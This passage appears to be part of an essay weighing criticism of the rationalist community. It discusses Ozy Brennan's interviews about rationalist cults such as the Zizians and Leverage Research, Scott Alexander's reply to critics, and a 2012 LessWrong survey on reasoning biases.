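In 2015, Travers called rationalism "a bit of a cult" in passing. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist, offered more evidence for that description in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), after interviewing ten people associated with dysfunctional groups on the edges of the community. There have been perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs. The worst, the Zizians, have links to six violent deaths.

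Brennan partly blames the Sequences, which imply that readers can learn an art of thinking that will solve their problems and make them part of a small elite shaping the future. This attracts people in serious trouble who want an authority to fix them. Distrust of experts can make things worse. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in two of the groups, said that members "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities".

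Much of what went wrong at Leverage Research, an organization that tried to develop a complete theory of psychology, came from excessive faith in a model. Its researchers diagrammed their own goals and beliefs, practised stating what they "really" believed, and then tried to live by the results. Someone who was briefly irritated with a partner might report not loving them and end the relationship. Some researchers later came to believe in demons, which had begun as a metaphor for mental processes.

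Travers's explanation fits less well. He describes people who find social life confusing and prefer to replace it with rules, but the groups that went wrong talked about social life incessantly. One person recalled tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip signalled an intention to let down one's comrades. Groups that were busy programming or writing papers did much better, apparently because they could fail at something and notice.

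Brennan calls the community as a whole "remarkably functional" and credits it with seeing the dangers of Covid and AI early. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only more interestingly so. Ten interviews can show how a bad group works, but not whether rationalists produce more of them than, say, yoga teachers or political activists.

### Noticing a fault and correcting it

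Alexander's general answer to critics is *Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls*. The skulls in the title stand for earlier people who tried and failed to remake the world by reason. Alexander invents a typical critic, who complains that rationalists think they are perfectly rational, despise academics and have a kind of religion. He replies that rationalists have discussed all these dangers for years. They prefer to call themselves "aspiring rationalists", and many keep public lists of their mistakes. In one survey, about 20 percent of rationalists over 30 had PhDs. He expects rationalists to keep making mistakes, but new ones.

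Alexander also concedes that there was "a lot of this" in the early days of Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Travers started commenting in 2007, so some of his complaints may have been accurate when he made them but become outdated later.

The PhD figure is weaker evidence than it looks, since a person can have a doctorate in computer science and still dismiss sociology. The made-up critic also leaves out Travers's main point. A commenter, Ashley Yakeley, made a similar observation about another critic, Will Wilkinson, summarizing his complaint as "getting the right answer to everything is typically the wrong goal". Travers says much the same about politics, and listing corrected errors doesn't address that objection.

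Another commenter, nelshoy, who was defending the community, distinguished between what rationalists do and what they have discussed and are aware of. People can easily be aware of a fault and still have it, just as most people who are always late know that they are. Alexander himself allows that knowing about some mistakes doesn't help people avoid them, and Yudkowsky had warned long before that learning about biases can make a clever person reason worse.

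Alexander gave some evidence about whether the training works in a 2009 LessWrong post, *Extreme Rationality: It's Not That Great*. He wrote that the community's teaching had given him a good deal of clarity but hardly any practical benefit that he could identify. This is one person's impression, though he had good reason to hope for more.

A 2012 analysis, *Participation in the LW Community Associated with Less Bias*, was more systematic. It used five questions on LessWrong's annual survey, adapted from research on common reasoning errors. In one question, Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Jack is looking at her. Many people answer incorrectly that there isn't enough information.

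Four of the questions allowed a comparison with published research. LessWrong members showed less bias than usual on all four, though they still showed clear bias on two or three. Members with closer ties to the community, such as those who had read more of the Sequences, did better on most of the questions, even after the analysis controlled for measures of intelligence.

These results favour the rationalists, but they don't show that LessWrong caused the difference. Members chose whether to join, how much to read and whether to answer the survey. People who already enjoyed careful reasoning may have been the most likely to finish several hundred thousand words about it, and those who finished may have recognized the type of question. A better test would assign the reading at random and measure participants' reasoning months later, preferably on problems that don't look like puzzles. For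 Travers's purposes, it would also need to include a political argument in which the participants wanted different things.
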